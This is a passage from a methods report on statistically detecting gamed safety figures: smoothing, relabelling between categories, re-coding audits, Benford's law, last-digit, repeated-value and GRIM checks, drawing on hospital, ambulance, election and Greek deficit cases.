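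Overdispersion makes smoothing harder to detect. Suppose a factory's honest counts have a mean of 40 and a variance of 120. A manager who secretly reports three-month averages cuts the variance to 40, the same as for a Poisson distribution with that mean, so the dispersion index looks normal. An official could have removed 98% of the variance from the US deaths in Kobak's example week, and the figures would still have varied more than Poisson counts.

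The analyst can first remove some of the systematic variation, for example by comparing Mondays only with Mondays, dividing by hours worked or subtracting a trend. Each adjustment she estimates from the data also absorbs some chance variation, so she has to reduce the degrees of freedom accordingly. Otherwise, honestly reported figures may look too smooth.

She can also compare the series with its own past or with similar organisations. If the factory's variance falls from 120 to 40 when a bonus for steady performance begins, the change is suspicious even though 40 is normal for Poisson counts. But this comparison needs more data, because both variances are uncertain. With 12 independent months before and 12 after, a standard test would detect a fall of that size only about half the time.

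### How many periods the test needs

The power of the dispersion index depends mainly on the number of periods, not on the number of incidents in each. The next table gives the approximate chance that a 5% test will detect smoothing, assuming honest counts follow a Poisson distribution and the average is not very small.

| Number of periods | Variance 25% too low | Variance 50% too low | Variance 75% too low |
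|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7% | 13% | 30% |
| 12 | 13% | 39% | 93% |
| 24 | 21% | 71% | over 99% |
| 36 | 29% | 88% | over 99% |
| 60 | 43% | 98% | over 99% |

An analyst needs about ten periods of data for an 80% chance of detecting smoothing that has removed three quarters of the variance, about 30 if it has removed half, and about 155 if it has removed a quarter. Thirty quarterly figures, such as an AI developer's totals of banned accounts, would take seven and a half years to collect. In a short series, even identical figures may be weak evidence of smoothing. If 20 incidents fall at random over four quarters, each quarter will have exactly five about 1% of the time.

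Bollen and Krepely's screen needs even longer records because it tests for a subtler pattern. In their simulations, it detected smoothed losses about 80% of the time with 120 months of returns, 50% with 60 months and 33% with 36 months.

Data from several sites can make up for a short history. If the sites are independent, the analyst can add their dispersion indices and their degrees of freedom. Ten factories with 12 monthly counts each have 110 degrees of freedom in total. If all ten had removed a quarter of the variance, the combined test would detect it about two thirds of the time, compared with 13% for one factory.

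## Cases that move between categories after a target changes

An analyst can test for smoothing with a single series, but needs at least two, one for each category, to find relabelled cases. Suppose a regulator begins to penalise severe accidents but still ignores minor ones. If a company relabels severe accidents as minor, severe accidents make up a smaller share of all accidents, but the total barely changes.

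### Testing the share and the counts

In an invented example, a company records 300 severe and 700 minor accidents in the year before the penalty, and 220 severe and 780 minor in the year after. The usual test compares the two shares:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the severe shares before and after, n₁ and n₂ are the total numbers of accidents, and p is the severe share in both years combined, 26%. The standard error is about 2 percentage points, so the fall from 30% to 22% has a z of about 4.1. Chance alone would produce a change this large about once in 20,000 times. The share is useful because it does not depend on how busy the company was. If the company does 10% more work and has 10% more accidents of both kinds, the share stays the same.

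The evidence that the missing severe accidents were recorded as minor is weaker than the evidence that the severe share fell. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the rise in minor accidents has a z of 80/√(700 + 780), or about 2.1, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 155. The unchanged total adds little, because two yearly totals of about 1,000 can easily differ by 88 by chance. A company that really prevented 80 severe accidents could therefore have reported the same total as before. With ten times as many accidents of each kind, the z for minor accidents would be 6.6, and chance could no longer explain the steady total.

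The next table compares relabelling with two innocent changes.

| What happened | Severe | Minor | Severe share | z, fall in share | z, rise in minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year before | 300 | 700 | 30% | – | – |
| Staff relabelled 80 severe accidents | 220 | 780 | 22% | 4.1 | 2.1 |
| The company prevented 80 severe accidents | 220 | 700 | 24% | 3.0 | 0 |
| Staff reported 364 more minor accidents | 300 | 1,064 | 22% | 4.4 | 8.7 |

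The share falls significantly in all three cases, so an analyst who tests only the share could wrongly accuse a company of gaming its figures when it had become safer or had persuaded its staff to report small accidents. She also has to look at both counts. Even then, a company that left 80 severe accidents out of its records would report the same figures as one that prevented them.

If clustering makes the variances of both counts three times as large, the 4.1 shrinks to 2.4 and the 2.1 to 1.2.

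### Trends and comparison groups

A comparison of two years can mistake a long decline for a response to the penalty. If the severe share has been falling by half a percentage point a month for two years, the second year's average will be six points below the first, even though nothing changed when the penalty began. An interrupted time series deals with this by estimating the trend and the jump together:

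Share in month t = a + bt + cDₜ + error

Dₜ is 0 before the penalty and 1 afterwards, so b is the monthly trend and c is the sudden change. The analyst can add another term to let the slope change too, which would pick up staff who gradually learn to relabel. She should also leave out the months between the announcement of the penalty and its start, because some staff will begin relabelling before it takes effect.

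This protection makes a real jump harder to detect. With 12 months on each side, allowing for a trend doubles the standard error of the jump. If the accidents in the example were spread evenly over the two years, the z of 4.1 would fall to about 2.

Organisations that the new rule does not cover can show what would have happened without it. Suppose similar companies in a neighbouring country have no penalty, and their severe share falls from 30% to 27% over the same period. The company's share fell five points more. With 1,000 accidents in each group and year, that difference has a z-score of only about 1.8. The comparison also relies on the severe shares of both groups changing by the same amount if there had been no penalty, which the analyst can partly check by comparing their earlier trends.

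### Which calls counted as category A

English ambulance trusts had a strong reason to relabel calls. A call that took nine minutes failed the category A target, but in category B it met the standard of 14 minutes for urban services or 19 for rural ones. The government also left the definition of category A to local discretion. According to Bevan and Hamblin, the share of emergency calls in category A varied fivefold between trusts, and this variation persisted from 2001 to 2005.

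Staff at many trusts alleged that control rooms put a call in category A only if they expected to reach it within eight minutes, or selectively reclassified calls after the incident. The inspectorate found hard evidence of this at only one trust, which stopped the practice. The 2006 audit later found reclassified calls at three trusts, so the inspectorate probably missed some cases.

The fivefold variation is poor evidence of gaming by itself. It already existed in 2001, the year before the first ambulance ratings, and differences in local definitions could explain it. But it makes the published percentages hard to compare, because a trust that puts many less urgent calls in category A is reporting on a different group of patients. A change in the share of calls that one trust put in category A when the ratings began would be better evidence of gaming than a difference between trusts.

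Even that test could miss the gaming that staff described. A trust that reaches 700 of its 1,000 category A calls in time can raise its result from 70% to 75% by moving 67 late calls out of the category, which makes the category 7% smaller. It can also reach 75% by bringing in 200 quick calls from category B, which makes the category 20% larger. If it instead swaps 50 late calls for 50 quick ones, it still reaches 75%, but the category's share of calls does not change.

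With record-level data, an analyst could calculate the share of calls in category A at each response time. Staff are supposed to choose the category before the crew arrives, so the share should not drop suddenly at the eight-minute target. If category A makes up 40% of calls reached in just under eight minutes but only 30% of those reached in just over eight, someone has probably downgraded late calls. Altered response times could cause a similar drop, so the analyst would also need the control room's log of category changes to tell the two apart.

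### Infections present on admission

Bastani and colleagues compared US states using a sample of Medicare stays from 2009 and 2010. In that sample, hospitals in the eight states with strict reporting rules recorded 198 of 1,731 infections as hospital-acquired (11.4%), compared with 538 of 6,390 elsewhere (8.4%). The difference has a z-score of about 3.9. The rates behind these shares show a less clear pattern.

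| Infections per 10,000 stays | Strict states | Other states | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as hospital-acquired | 8.6 | 7.8 | 1.2 |
| Recorded as present on admission | 66.4 | 84.7 | 8.5 |
| Both | 75.0 | 92.5 | – |

Hospitals in the other states recorded 18 more infections per 10,000 stays as present on admission and less than one fewer as hospital-acquired. If they had only moved infections from one category to the other, the two gaps would be about equal. Adjusting for patients' health and other differences brings the gaps closer together, to about 12 and 5, and makes both statistically significant.

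The remaining mismatch matters because the estimate of 10,817 relabelled infections a year uses the entire larger gap. Hospitals in the other states reported about 5,400 hospital-acquired infections a year. If they also relabelled 10,817, their true total was about 16,200, or 23 per 10,000 stays, which is nearly three times the rate reported by hospitals in the strict states. Some of that difference could be real, since hospitals in the strict states scored better on most measures of care. Those hospitals may also have relabelled some infections. But part of the difference could arise because the other states had sicker patients, if the adjustments didn't fully account for that.

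The estimate is also imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 5,871 to 12,641 for urinary infections and 99 to 3,023 for bloodstream infections. Bloodstream infections account for $173 million of the $200 million cost, and the interval for that part runs from $2.2 million to $989 million. The result depends on how strict the rules were. States that merely had a reporting system did not differ significantly from states without one, which Bastani and colleagues take as a sign that reporting rules work only when they hold hospitals to account.

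They ruled out a before-and-after comparison. But in October 2007, a year before it stopped paying for the infections, Medicare began to require a marker for conditions present on admission, according to *Assessment of Hospital Reporting of Present on Admission Indicators on Medicare Claims* (2012), a report by the US health department's Office of Inspector General. That leaves up to 12 months of earlier data for an interrupted time series, although hospitals were still learning to use the marker.

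### Mortality ratios in English hospitals

An organisation can also improve an indicator by moving cases between categories that the formula uses to adjust for risk. The hospital standardised mortality ratio is an example:

Ratio = 100 × observed deaths / expected deaths

Analysts use the diagnoses that hospitals record to calculate how many patients are expected to die. If a hospital adds heart failure to the record of a patient who came in with pneumonia, the patient moves into a higher-risk group and the number of expected deaths rises. The ratio of actual to expected deaths then falls, even though the same patients die.

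English hospitals' ratios of actual to expected deaths fell quickly in the 2000s. Straight Statistics' *The coding maze* reports that the ratio published by the analysis company Dr Foster fell by 7% in one year, and that a similar index from another company, CHKS, fell by 50% in five years. Actual deaths in English NHS hospitals did not fall. If deaths stayed level while the ratio halved, expected deaths must have doubled.

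The doubling has a plausible innocent cause. CHKS considers it likely that a new payment system had encouraged hospitals to look more carefully at their codes, and that the Audit Commission and others had told them to code more accurately. It rejects the idea that patients had become so much sicker. More complete records are an improvement, but they made the fall in the index nearly useless as evidence of safer care.

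Differences in coding also distort comparisons between hospitals. In 2009 some hospitals recorded an average of three diagnoses per patient and others four and a half, a wider gap than the change that had halved the CHKS index. A graph from Dr Foster's research unit shows that a hospital with 2.5 codes per patient would have a ratio 15 to 20 points higher than one with 5.5 to 6, although the company held that the number of codes had no significant effect on its ratio. The points on the graph are widely scattered, and hospitals that code more may differ in other ways, so the graph does not show how much of the difference in ratios is due to coding.

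Dr Foster rated Mid Staffordshire the ninth safest trust in England in 2009, while the regulator called it "appalling". Hawkes (2010) reports in *Patient coding and the ratings game* that the trust's death rate after a broken hip was 19.87, on a scale where the national average is 100. That was less than half the rate of any other hospital in the top 30. Hawkes also reports growing evidence that coding had made Mid Staffordshire and some other poor hospitals look better than they were.

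The code for palliative care, which aims to comfort patients rather than cure them, can have an especially large effect on a hospital's ratio of actual to expected deaths. Some ratios adjust for patients with this code and others exclude them. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 deaths and 1,000 expected deaths, and it adds the code to 100 patients. If the formula raises the expected risk of death for each of those 100 patients from 20% to 70%, expected deaths rise by 50 and the ratio falls from 100 to about 95. An analyst could compare the share of patients with the code before and after the formula began to adjust for it, and check any jump against the palliative care team's list of patients.

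Poor coding can also make a hospital look worse than it is. More than half of the trusts that did badly on a later mortality indicator blamed coding, especially of palliative care, according to HSJ's *Trusts blame high SHMIs on poor coding*. A trust with a bad score has a reason to blame coding, so the claim needs checking. As a first step, Mohammed and Stevens (2013), in *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio*, plotted observed and expected deaths separately for an English trust whose ratio had risen from 99 to 118 in a year. If observed deaths had stayed level, expected deaths would have had to fall by 16%, and the next step would be to examine the coding rather than care on the wards.

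### Definitions, detection and case mix

A new definition, such as an AI developer's change to what counts as a ban, can move many cases in one day. The figures should then show a sharp break on the date it takes effect, at every organisation that uses it. The best check is to apply both definitions to the same cases. Auditors did this for Welsh ambulances, whose call categories differed slightly from England's. In a sample of 471,000 emergency calls, Wales would have had only 0.6% more category A calls under English rules, so the difference in definitions could not explain why Wales did so much worse on the eight-minute target.

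When a case's category depends on timing, it is harder to tell relabelling from better detection, such as testing patients on arrival. Michael Calderwood, who led a study of the Medicare payment rule, told Infection Control Today that the rule seemed mostly to have changed coding practices. He left open whether hospitals were using the codes incorrectly or trying harder to document conditions on arrival.

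Case mix, the range of patients or incidents an organisation deals with, can change too. Researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, studied why hospitals were putting more patients in the highest billing category. According to Medical Economics, they estimated that changes in patients and hospitals alone would have produced a 13% increase, and attributed the rest to coding. The extra coding was worth $14.6 billion in payments in 2019. The researchers adjusted for patients' other illnesses, among other factors, but hospitals code those illnesses themselves too. If hospitals had begun to record them more fully, patients would look sicker than before and the study would underestimate the change in coding.

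### Re-coding a blind sample

In re-coding, trained people classify old cases again from their descriptions. For the HHS Office of Inspector General's *National DRG Validation Study* (1988), specialists used medical records from 239 hospitals to work out the correct payment category for each patient.

To distinguish relabelling from other explanations, the auditor randomly samples cases from each category, both before and after the target changed. She removes the original category, the date, the name of the site and anything else that reveals which category would suit the organisation, such as an ambulance's response time. At least two people then classify each case independently under the same written definition. If the definition has changed, they apply both versions to every case.

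| Explanation | "Minor" cases that re-coders call severe | Severe share after re-coding |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | More after the change | Stays the same |
| New definition | More after the change by the old definition, but not by the new one | Stays the same under either definition |
| More minor cases reported | No increase | Falls, with the severe count steady |
| Fewer severe cases | No increase | Falls, with the severe count down |

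In the accident example, suppose re-coders would call 35 (5%) of the first year's 700 minor accidents severe, because some cases are borderline and staff make mistakes. If staff relabelled 80 severe accidents as minor the next year, re-coders would call 115 of the 780 minor accidents severe, or about 15%. With a sample of 200 minor accidents from each year, the auditor would have about a 90% chance of detecting the difference. A detected difference would be much stronger evidence of a transfer than the z of 2.1 from the published counts, and the audit requires reading only 400 descriptions.

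Two reviews of American hospital records show why the sample has to contain enough of the relevant cases. At the University of Michigan, Bastani and colleagues read 80 records of urinary infections linked to catheters and found that coders had wrongly marked 18 (22.5%) as present on admission. The HHS Office of Inspector General had coders check 5,491 present-on-admission markers on 698 claims from across the country and found only 3% wrong. This second review was larger but covered every diagnosis. At the rates in Bastani and colleagues' data, 698 hospital stays would include only about six of the infections their study examined. The patients in the second review had also left hospital in October 2008, the first month of the payment rule, so hospitals had had little time to respond to it. The reviewers worked from the claims as well as the medical records, so they could see the original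 markers.

Carelessness and gaming can produce the same overall error rate, so the auditor should also count how many errors helped the organisation. If re-coders disagree with 40 labels and honest mistakes are equally likely to help or hurt the organisation, 30 or more would go in the same direction only about once in 500 times.

Coding errors can fall mostly in one direction even when nobody intends to deceive. Hospital staff told Bastani and colleagues that coders have little medical training and depend on doctors' notes, which are often incomplete. Some billing software fills in the better-paying diagnosis automatically, and a coder who is unsure may leave it there. Of the 180 errors the Inspector General's reviewers found, 32 involved conditions that were still developing when the patient arrived, such as pneumonia and urinary infections. Two careful coders could disagree about many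 of these, so the auditor should measure how often her own re-coders disagree with each other before blaming the hospital.

Re-coders can judge a case only by its description. If a supervisor changes "broken wrist" to "sore wrist" along with the category, the re-coders will agree with the false label. The auditor should use the earliest surviving account, such as the recording of the emergency call, the nurse's first note or the original version of an incident report.

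## Digit and arithmetic checks

Without the original records, an auditor cannot re-code cases, but she can still check whether the digits of the reported numbers look natural and whether the arithmetic is possible. These checks mainly catch figures that somebody invented or copied. They rarely catch relabelling, because a hospital that moves a few infections to another category still reports counts with ordinary digits.

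### Benford's law

In many collections of numbers, far more begin with 1 than with 9. Benford's law gives the expected share of numbers whose first digit is d:

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

| First digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share | 30.1% | 17.6% | 12.5% | 9.7% | 7.9% | 6.7% | 5.8% | 5.1% | 4.6% |

The astronomer Simon Newcomb noticed the pattern in 1881, when he saw that the first pages of books of logarithms were more worn than the rest. The physicist Frank Benford rediscovered it in 1938.

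Steady growth shows why the pattern arises. Suppose an investment of $100 doubles every year. Its value begins with 1 for the 12 months it takes to reach $200. It then begins with 2 for seven months, until it reaches $300, but it begins with 9 for less than two months, between $900 and $1,000. Growing from $100 to $1,000 takes about 40 months, and the first digit is 1 for 12 of them, or 30%. The same cycle then repeats from $1,000 to $10,000.

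More generally, the law holds when the logarithms of the numbers are spread evenly. On a logarithmic scale, the distance from 1 to 2 is 0.301 and from 9 to 10 is 0.046, so more numbers fall in the first interval. Data that span several orders of magnitude, such as city populations or company sales, often come close to this.

Many safety indicators do not follow Benford's law, which predicts how often each digit appears as the first digit of a number. A factory that averages 40 incidents a month will usually report a number that begins with 3 or 4, and most hospital trusts near the 92% waiting-time standard report a percentage that begins with 9. A cap or a reporting cutoff also distorts the digits. If railways had to report only accidents that cost more than $12,000, an unusually large share of the reported costs would begin with 1. The law also does not apply to numbers that people assign,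 such as telephone numbers or prices like $9.99. It is more likely to fit repair costs that range from hundreds of dollars to millions, if the records include all of them.

### Greek deficit figures

The best-known application of Benford's law to official statistics concerns the European Union, whose members have agreed to limit their budget deficits and so have a reason to understate them. *Fact and Fiction in EU-Governmental Economic Data* (Rauch, Goettsche and colleagues, 2011) tested the figures that governments had sent to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. According to *How Benford's law could have prevented the Greek disaster* (Muller, 2011), the test used about 130 values per country per year over 11 years, including total debt, cash reserves and civil servants' pensions. Among euro countries, Greece deviated most from the law. Its figures for 2000, the year before it joined the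 euro, looked especially suspect.

Greece really had misreported its finances. Harford (2011) recounts in *Look out for No. 1* that in late 2009 its incoming prime minister announced that the deficit was about 12.5% of GDP, not 3.7%. But Rauch and colleagues published their test after this was known, and Eurostat had become suspicious without it. *The Greek data crises* describes 2009 as the second severe crisis over Greek fiscal data in a few years and notes that Eurostat had been discussing budget statistics with Greece far more often than with other countries.

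One correct result is also limited evidence that the test works. The euro had 17 members in 2011, so a random ranking would have put Greece first about 6% of the time. Harford reports that Romania, Latvia and Belgium also had abnormal digits, and that the returns Bernard Madoff invented for his investment fraud fitted Benford's law.

The result for a single year is imprecise. Even if 130 honestly reported values follow Benford's law and are independent, the share that begins with 1 can easily be anywhere from 22% to 38%. The values in government accounts are also not independent, because some are sums of others.

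*Deficit versus social statistics* (2014), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, compared the deficit data with social security statistics, which governments have less reason to manipulate because the EU does not use them to police deficits. In 26 of the 27 member states, the social security statistics fitted Benford's law considerably better than the deficit data did. The researchers conclude that governments widely report incorrect deficit data. However, the gap would also appear in almost every country if honest deficit figures fit the law less well, for example because they span a narrower range. The evidence of manipulation would be stronger if the gap were largest in the countries and years with the strongest incentive to cheat.

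### A test that failed on elections

Some political scientists have applied Benford's law to vote counts. They usually test the second digit, because the first depends too heavily on the size of the voting district. Under the law, the expected share of second digits falls gradually from 12.0% for 0 to 8.5% for 9, and their expected average is 4.187.

Deckert, Myagkov and Ordeshook (2011), in *Benford's Law and the Detection of Election Fraud*, simulated elections between two candidates in 1,000 districts of varying size, then added fraud by transferring an average of 15% of the loser's votes to the winner. They tested, at the 1% significance level, whether each candidate's average second digit differed from 4.187, the value Benford's law predicts. Without fraud, it differed in 57 of 170 results (34%), when about two would be expected by chance. With fraud, it differed in 68 of 170 (40%).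 The test gave many false alarms, and a large fraud hardly changed how often it flagged a result.

They also used real elections where they knew a good deal about the fraud. In the November 2004 run-off for Ukraine's presidency, officials added more than a million invented votes. The Supreme Court ordered a new vote, which was held in December and closely observed. Benford's law predicts an average second digit of 4.187. Across 755 counties, the average for the turnout figures was 4.22 in the fraudulent round and 4.39 in the clean one, so the fraudulent round fitted the law better. But the standard error of each average is about 0.10, which puts even 4.39 within about two standard errors of the prediction. The result is therefore best read as a failure to detect the fraud, rather than as a sign of fraud in the wrong round.

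The result from Ukraine's 2007 parliamentary election is harder to attribute to chance. In the Donetsk region, officials took 100,000 to 160,000 votes from the Party of Regions and gave them to the Socialists. More than half of the Socialists' 190,000 votes there were false, yet their average second digit was 4.08, well within the range expected by chance. The Party of Regions had lost less than a tenth of its votes, but its average second digit was 3.66, about nine standard errors below the expected value.

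The size of the voting precincts explains the low average. Where the party won between 100 and 1,000 votes, its average second digit was 4.43. Where it won more, the average was only 1.00, probably because few precincts were large enough for it to win much more than 1,000 votes, so most of those counts began with 10, 11 or 12. This innocent limit on size affected the digits much more than the fraud did.

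Walter Mebane, the political scientist who had promoted the second-digit test, replied in *Comment on “Benford's Law and the Detection of Election Fraud”* (2011). He objected that the simulations were bound to fail because they used normal distributions, whose second digits do not generally follow Benford's law. He also objected to testing whole counties, since he had designed the test for precincts. But he agreed that an average significantly different from 4.187 is not evidence of fraud. Votes for president in Los Angeles deviated strongly in 2000 and 2004, yet he pointed out that no reasonable person believes massive fraud went unnoticed there.

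Mebane thinks the test might still work if analysts first establish which digits a normal election produces. Similarly, an auditor who wants to use Benford's law on safety figures should first show that honest figures of the same kind follow it.

### Last digits

The last digit of a large count is a better place to look for invented figures, because it hardly depends on what the count measures. If counts range over several hundred, 341 is about as likely as 347. Lower last digits are slightly more common where the distribution slopes downwards, but the upward slope on the other side of the peak roughly cancels this out. Each digit from 0 to 9 should therefore appear about 10% of the time.

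*What the Numbers Say* (Beber and Scacco, 2012) shows that the last digits of counts are about equally common for a wide range of distributions. The counts should have a standard deviation of at least about 10, few should have only one or two digits, and they should not cluster at a fixed maximum. A site with about three incidents a month fails these conditions, and nearly all its monthly counts would end in a digit from 1 to 5.

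People are bad at inventing random digits. In one experiment that Beber and Scacco describe, 458 students each wrote a sequence of 25 digits. They favoured 1, 2 and 3, and 70% never wrote the same digit twice in a row, although a random sequence of that length has only an 8% chance of containing no such repeats. Beber and Scacco also cite three investigations by the US Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct cases in health research. Last digits were unevenly distributed in the questioned data but not in unquestioned data from the same cases, and each researcher eventually admitted a fault or accepted the finding.

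To test the digits, the analyst compares the observed number of each digit (O) with the expected number (E):

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

Suppose an auditor has 200 counts, of which 34 end in 0, 30 end in 5 and 17 end in each of the other eight digits. She expects 20 of each, so χ² = (14² + 10² + 8 × 3²)/20 = 18.4. Ten digits give 9 degrees of freedom, so the p-value is about 0.03.

Rounding explains this result as well as invention does. If staff recorded 170 counts exactly, with 17 ending in each digit, and rounded the other 30 to a multiple of five, the auditor would see the same pattern. Heaping at whole minutes in ambulance records presents the same problem. The experiment gives a reason to suspect rounding, since the students tended to avoid 0 and 5 when they invented digits.

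An excess of final zeros can still come from fraud. Beber and Scacco obtained handwritten polling-station results from Plateau state, Nigeria, for the 2003 presidential election, in which observers reported widespread fraud. Far too many counts ended in zero, while the last digits from a Swedish election were evenly spread. Nearly all the evidence came from the zeros, and when they were left out, the remaining digits gave a p-value of 0.11.

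Beber and Scacco doubted that officials had merely rounded, partly because wards with suspicious digits had no more addition errors than other wards, and possibly fewer. If an official rounds the total number of votes but records each party's votes exactly, the parties' votes will often not add up to the total. Beber and Scacco suggest that officials chose a round total first and then invented party votes to match it.

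Their second reason comes from comparing two presidential elections in Senegal. The 2000 election was widely regarded as clean, and its last digits showed no significant unevenness (p-values of 0.45 and 0.80 for two sets of counts). The disputed 2007 election had too many zeros (p-values of 0.001 and 0.002). If rounding were the local custom, it should have appeared in both years. The difference makes fraud more plausible, although different staff or procedures in 2007 could also have led to more rounding.

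The auditor with 200 counts can make similar comparisons by checking whether the categories add up to the totals, and whether the same staff also favour 0 and 5 in figures that carry no reward. She needs about 170 counts to have an 80% chance of detecting a pattern like the one in the example. One site that reports monthly would take 14 years to produce them, so in practice she would have to combine sites.

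### Repeated values

Someone who fabricates precise measurements may reuse the same values. Simonsohn (2019), in *Number-Bunching*, developed a test for this while examining a psychology paper on hand sanitiser use in Chinese factories. The researchers had weighed how much sanitiser workers used, to a hundredth of a gram.

The test first measures how often values repeat. If fᵢ is the number of times that value i appears, the average frequency is:

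AF = Σ fᵢ² / Σ fᵢ

The average frequency for the three values 11, 15 and 15 is (1² + 2²)/3, or 1.67. If every value in a data set is different, the average frequency is 1.

The next step is to work out how much repetition to expect by chance. Simonsohn separated each weight into whole grams and decimals, so that 52.45 became 52 and .45, and then shuffled the decimals among the observations. He repeated this many times to see how often the shuffled data had as much repetition as the real data.

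The test estimated that chance would produce so many repeated values 23 times in 10,000 for one of the paper's experiments, and less than once in a million for another, in which the values 58.35, 58.36 and 58.38 each appeared eight times. The test did not flag either of two comparison data sets, one of real weights from an unrelated study and one that Simonsohn simulated.

Ordinary rounding does not explain the result, because shuffling leaves the number of rounded decimals unchanged. When Simonsohn removed the round numbers, the remaining data looked even more unusual. He also found that the same decimals were common in both experiments (a correlation of 0.54), even though the experiments took place three years apart, in different factories and with different scales. Honest weighing seems unlikely to produce this match. The paper's first two authors asked the journal to retract the paper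 after seeing a draft of his analysis. The digits do not show who altered the data or at what stage.

The test requires record-level data that is more precise than anyone needs, so that the final decimals are effectively random. Repair costs in dollars and cents might qualify, but monthly incident counts do not, because a small factory often has the same count in several months.

### Benford proportions around a cutoff

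*Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores*, the July 2026 proposal, uses Benford's nine percentages to test for manipulation around a cutoff when a score takes only separate values, such as whole minutes. It does not examine the digits of the scores, so the scores do not have to follow Benford's law.

The method sorts the records on each side of the cutoff by their distance from it and divides them into nine groups. The nearest group contains 30.1% of the records on that side, the next 17.6%, and so on down to 4.6% for the farthest. The method then keeps only the nearest group and divides it the same way. It repeats this step, moving closer to the cutoff each time, until there are too few distinct values to match the nine percentages well.

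Finally, the method checks whether the two sides are mirror images. If they are, the boundaries between the groups should be equally far from the cutoff on both sides. One version of the test applies each side's boundaries to the other and calculates the share of records between them. If these shares differ from Benford's percentages by more than 0.6 percentage points on average, the sides count as asymmetric. This version checks each side separately, so it can also indicate which one is unusual.

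The test's main weakness is that unaltered data need not be symmetrical. If ambulance calls become steadily rarer as response times lengthen, more calls will fall just below eight minutes than just above, and the test can flag a service that altered nothing. A density test allows for this decline.

The 1,000 simulations used to evaluate the method had perfectly symmetrical data and an off-centre test interval. The test found an asymmetry on the expected side 95.3% of the time, but nobody had moved any records, so the simulations do not measure how well it detects manipulation. It also flagged two real data sets, on Turkish local elections and Colombian student aid, that had passed density tests. Neither contains known manipulation, so these results could be false alarms or cases that the density tests missed. An auditor could use the method to decide where to look more closely, but a positive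 result is weaker evidence than a clear jump in density.

### Percentages that cannot exist

The GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means) uses arithmetic to check whether a reported percentage is possible, since it must equal a whole number of cases divided by the total. Suppose a company reports that an alarm failed in 3.1% of 64 trials. Two failures out of 64 are 3.125%, which rounds to 3.1%, so the figure is possible. With 50 trials, one failure is 2% and two are 4%, so no number of failures gives 3.1%. Either the percentage or the number of trials is wrong, or the company has not fully explained how it calculated the figure.

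*The GRIM Test* (Brown and Heathers, 2017) introduced a test for averages of whole-number data, such as answers on a scale from 1 to 7. The free program scrutiny runs the test, and its guide, *GRIM*, also covers percentages.

The test works best with small samples. There are 1,001 percentages with one decimal place, from 0.0% to 100.0%, but 50 trials can produce only 51 of them, so a percentage picked at random has about a 5% chance of being possible. With 500 trials the chance is about half, and with 1,000 or more every such percentage is possible, so the test can't detect anything. If the company rounds to whole percentages, the test stops working at 100 trials.

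Impossible figures are common in published research. Brown and Heathers could apply the test to 71 of 260 recent psychology articles. Of these, 36 had at least one inconsistent average, and 16 had several. They asked for the data behind 21 articles and received nine sets, all of which confirmed at least one reporting error. Three of the nine articles needed extensive corrections. The test is good at finding errors, but these results do not show that any of them were deliberate.

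A typing mistake or rounding error can produce an impossible figure, and so can an innocently misstated denominator. If 18 of the 50 alarm trials were invalid and the company left them out, one failure in the remaining 32 would be 3.1%, a figure that is impossible with 50 trials. Weighted percentages can also fail the check because they are not a simple count divided by a total. The auditor should ask for the number of failures, the number of valid trials and the formula before she suspects manipulation.

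A similar check is whether parts add up to their total. Deckert and colleagues report that 68 of their simulated results with fraud differed significantly from 4.187 and 102 did not, which makes 170, but one sentence gives the total as 180, evidently by mistake. In Plateau state, suspicious wards had no more addition errors than others, which suggests that correct arithmetic is not a reliable sign of honesty. Someone who invents a count and calculates the percentage from it will also pass the GRIM test.

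### Choosing a check

The next table gives the sample sizes needed for an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level, where a simple calculation is possible. The calculation for Benford's law is based on the assumption that honest figures follow the law and invented figures begin with each digit equally often.

| Check | Data needed | Sample size | What a failure establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
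| Benford's law, first digits | Figures that span several orders of magnitude | About 40 if all are invented, 600 if a quarter are | The digits differ from the law, perhaps because of a cap or a narrow range |
| Last digits | Exact counts, mostly of three digits or more | About 170 for the pattern in the example | Some digits are too common, through rounding or invention |
| Repeated values | Record-level measurements with effectively random decimals | Depends on precision; one part of Simonsohn's data had 2,032 values | Values repeat too often, perhaps because of copying or a faulty instrument |
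| Benford proportions at a cutoff | Scores with many distinct values on both sides | No established minimum | The two sides differ in shape, which can happen honestly |
| GRIM | One percentage and its denominator | Fewer than 1,000 cases, for one decimal place | The figure and denominator do not match as described |

Only GRIM gives a result that does not depend on probability, and an outsider can run it on a single published figure. It is therefore a sensible first check, along with adding up the parts. The last-digit and repeated-value tests are worth running when an organisation releases detailed records. Benford's law is the hardest to justify for most safety indicators because their genuine values rarely span several orders of magnitude.

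## Separating falsified records from changed work

Suppose an emergency department's records show 130 patients leaving in the ten minutes before a time limit, when an analyst would expect 100. Doctors may have shortened the waits of 30 patients by hurrying them through, or a clerk may have typed earlier times for 30 patients who left late, without changing how long they waited. Both would produce the same histogram, so a bunching estimate or a density test would give the same result in either case.

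Some practices fall between falsifying records and changing the work. The Agency for Clinical Innovation's *ED time based targets* summarises a study of four New Zealand sites where staff gamed a similar target by "clock-stopping" and by moving patients to short-stay units or observation beds. Ending a patient's recorded stay before the patient leaves falsifies the record. Moving the patient to an observation bed keeps the record accurate, but the patient may still be waiting for the same decision.

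### England's four-hour target

From December 2004, English emergency departments had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered the target to 95% in November 2010. In 2011/12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week paid a fine of about $300 for each late patient, more than twice the average payment for treating one. Managers whose hospitals kept missing the target were likely to lose their jobs.

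Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, used a bunching estimator to measure how hospitals responded, with data on 24.7 million visits to 184 departments between April 2011 and March 2013. They used ten-minute bins and a tenth-degree polynomial, and excluded the window from 180 to 400 minutes, choosing its lower edge by eye.

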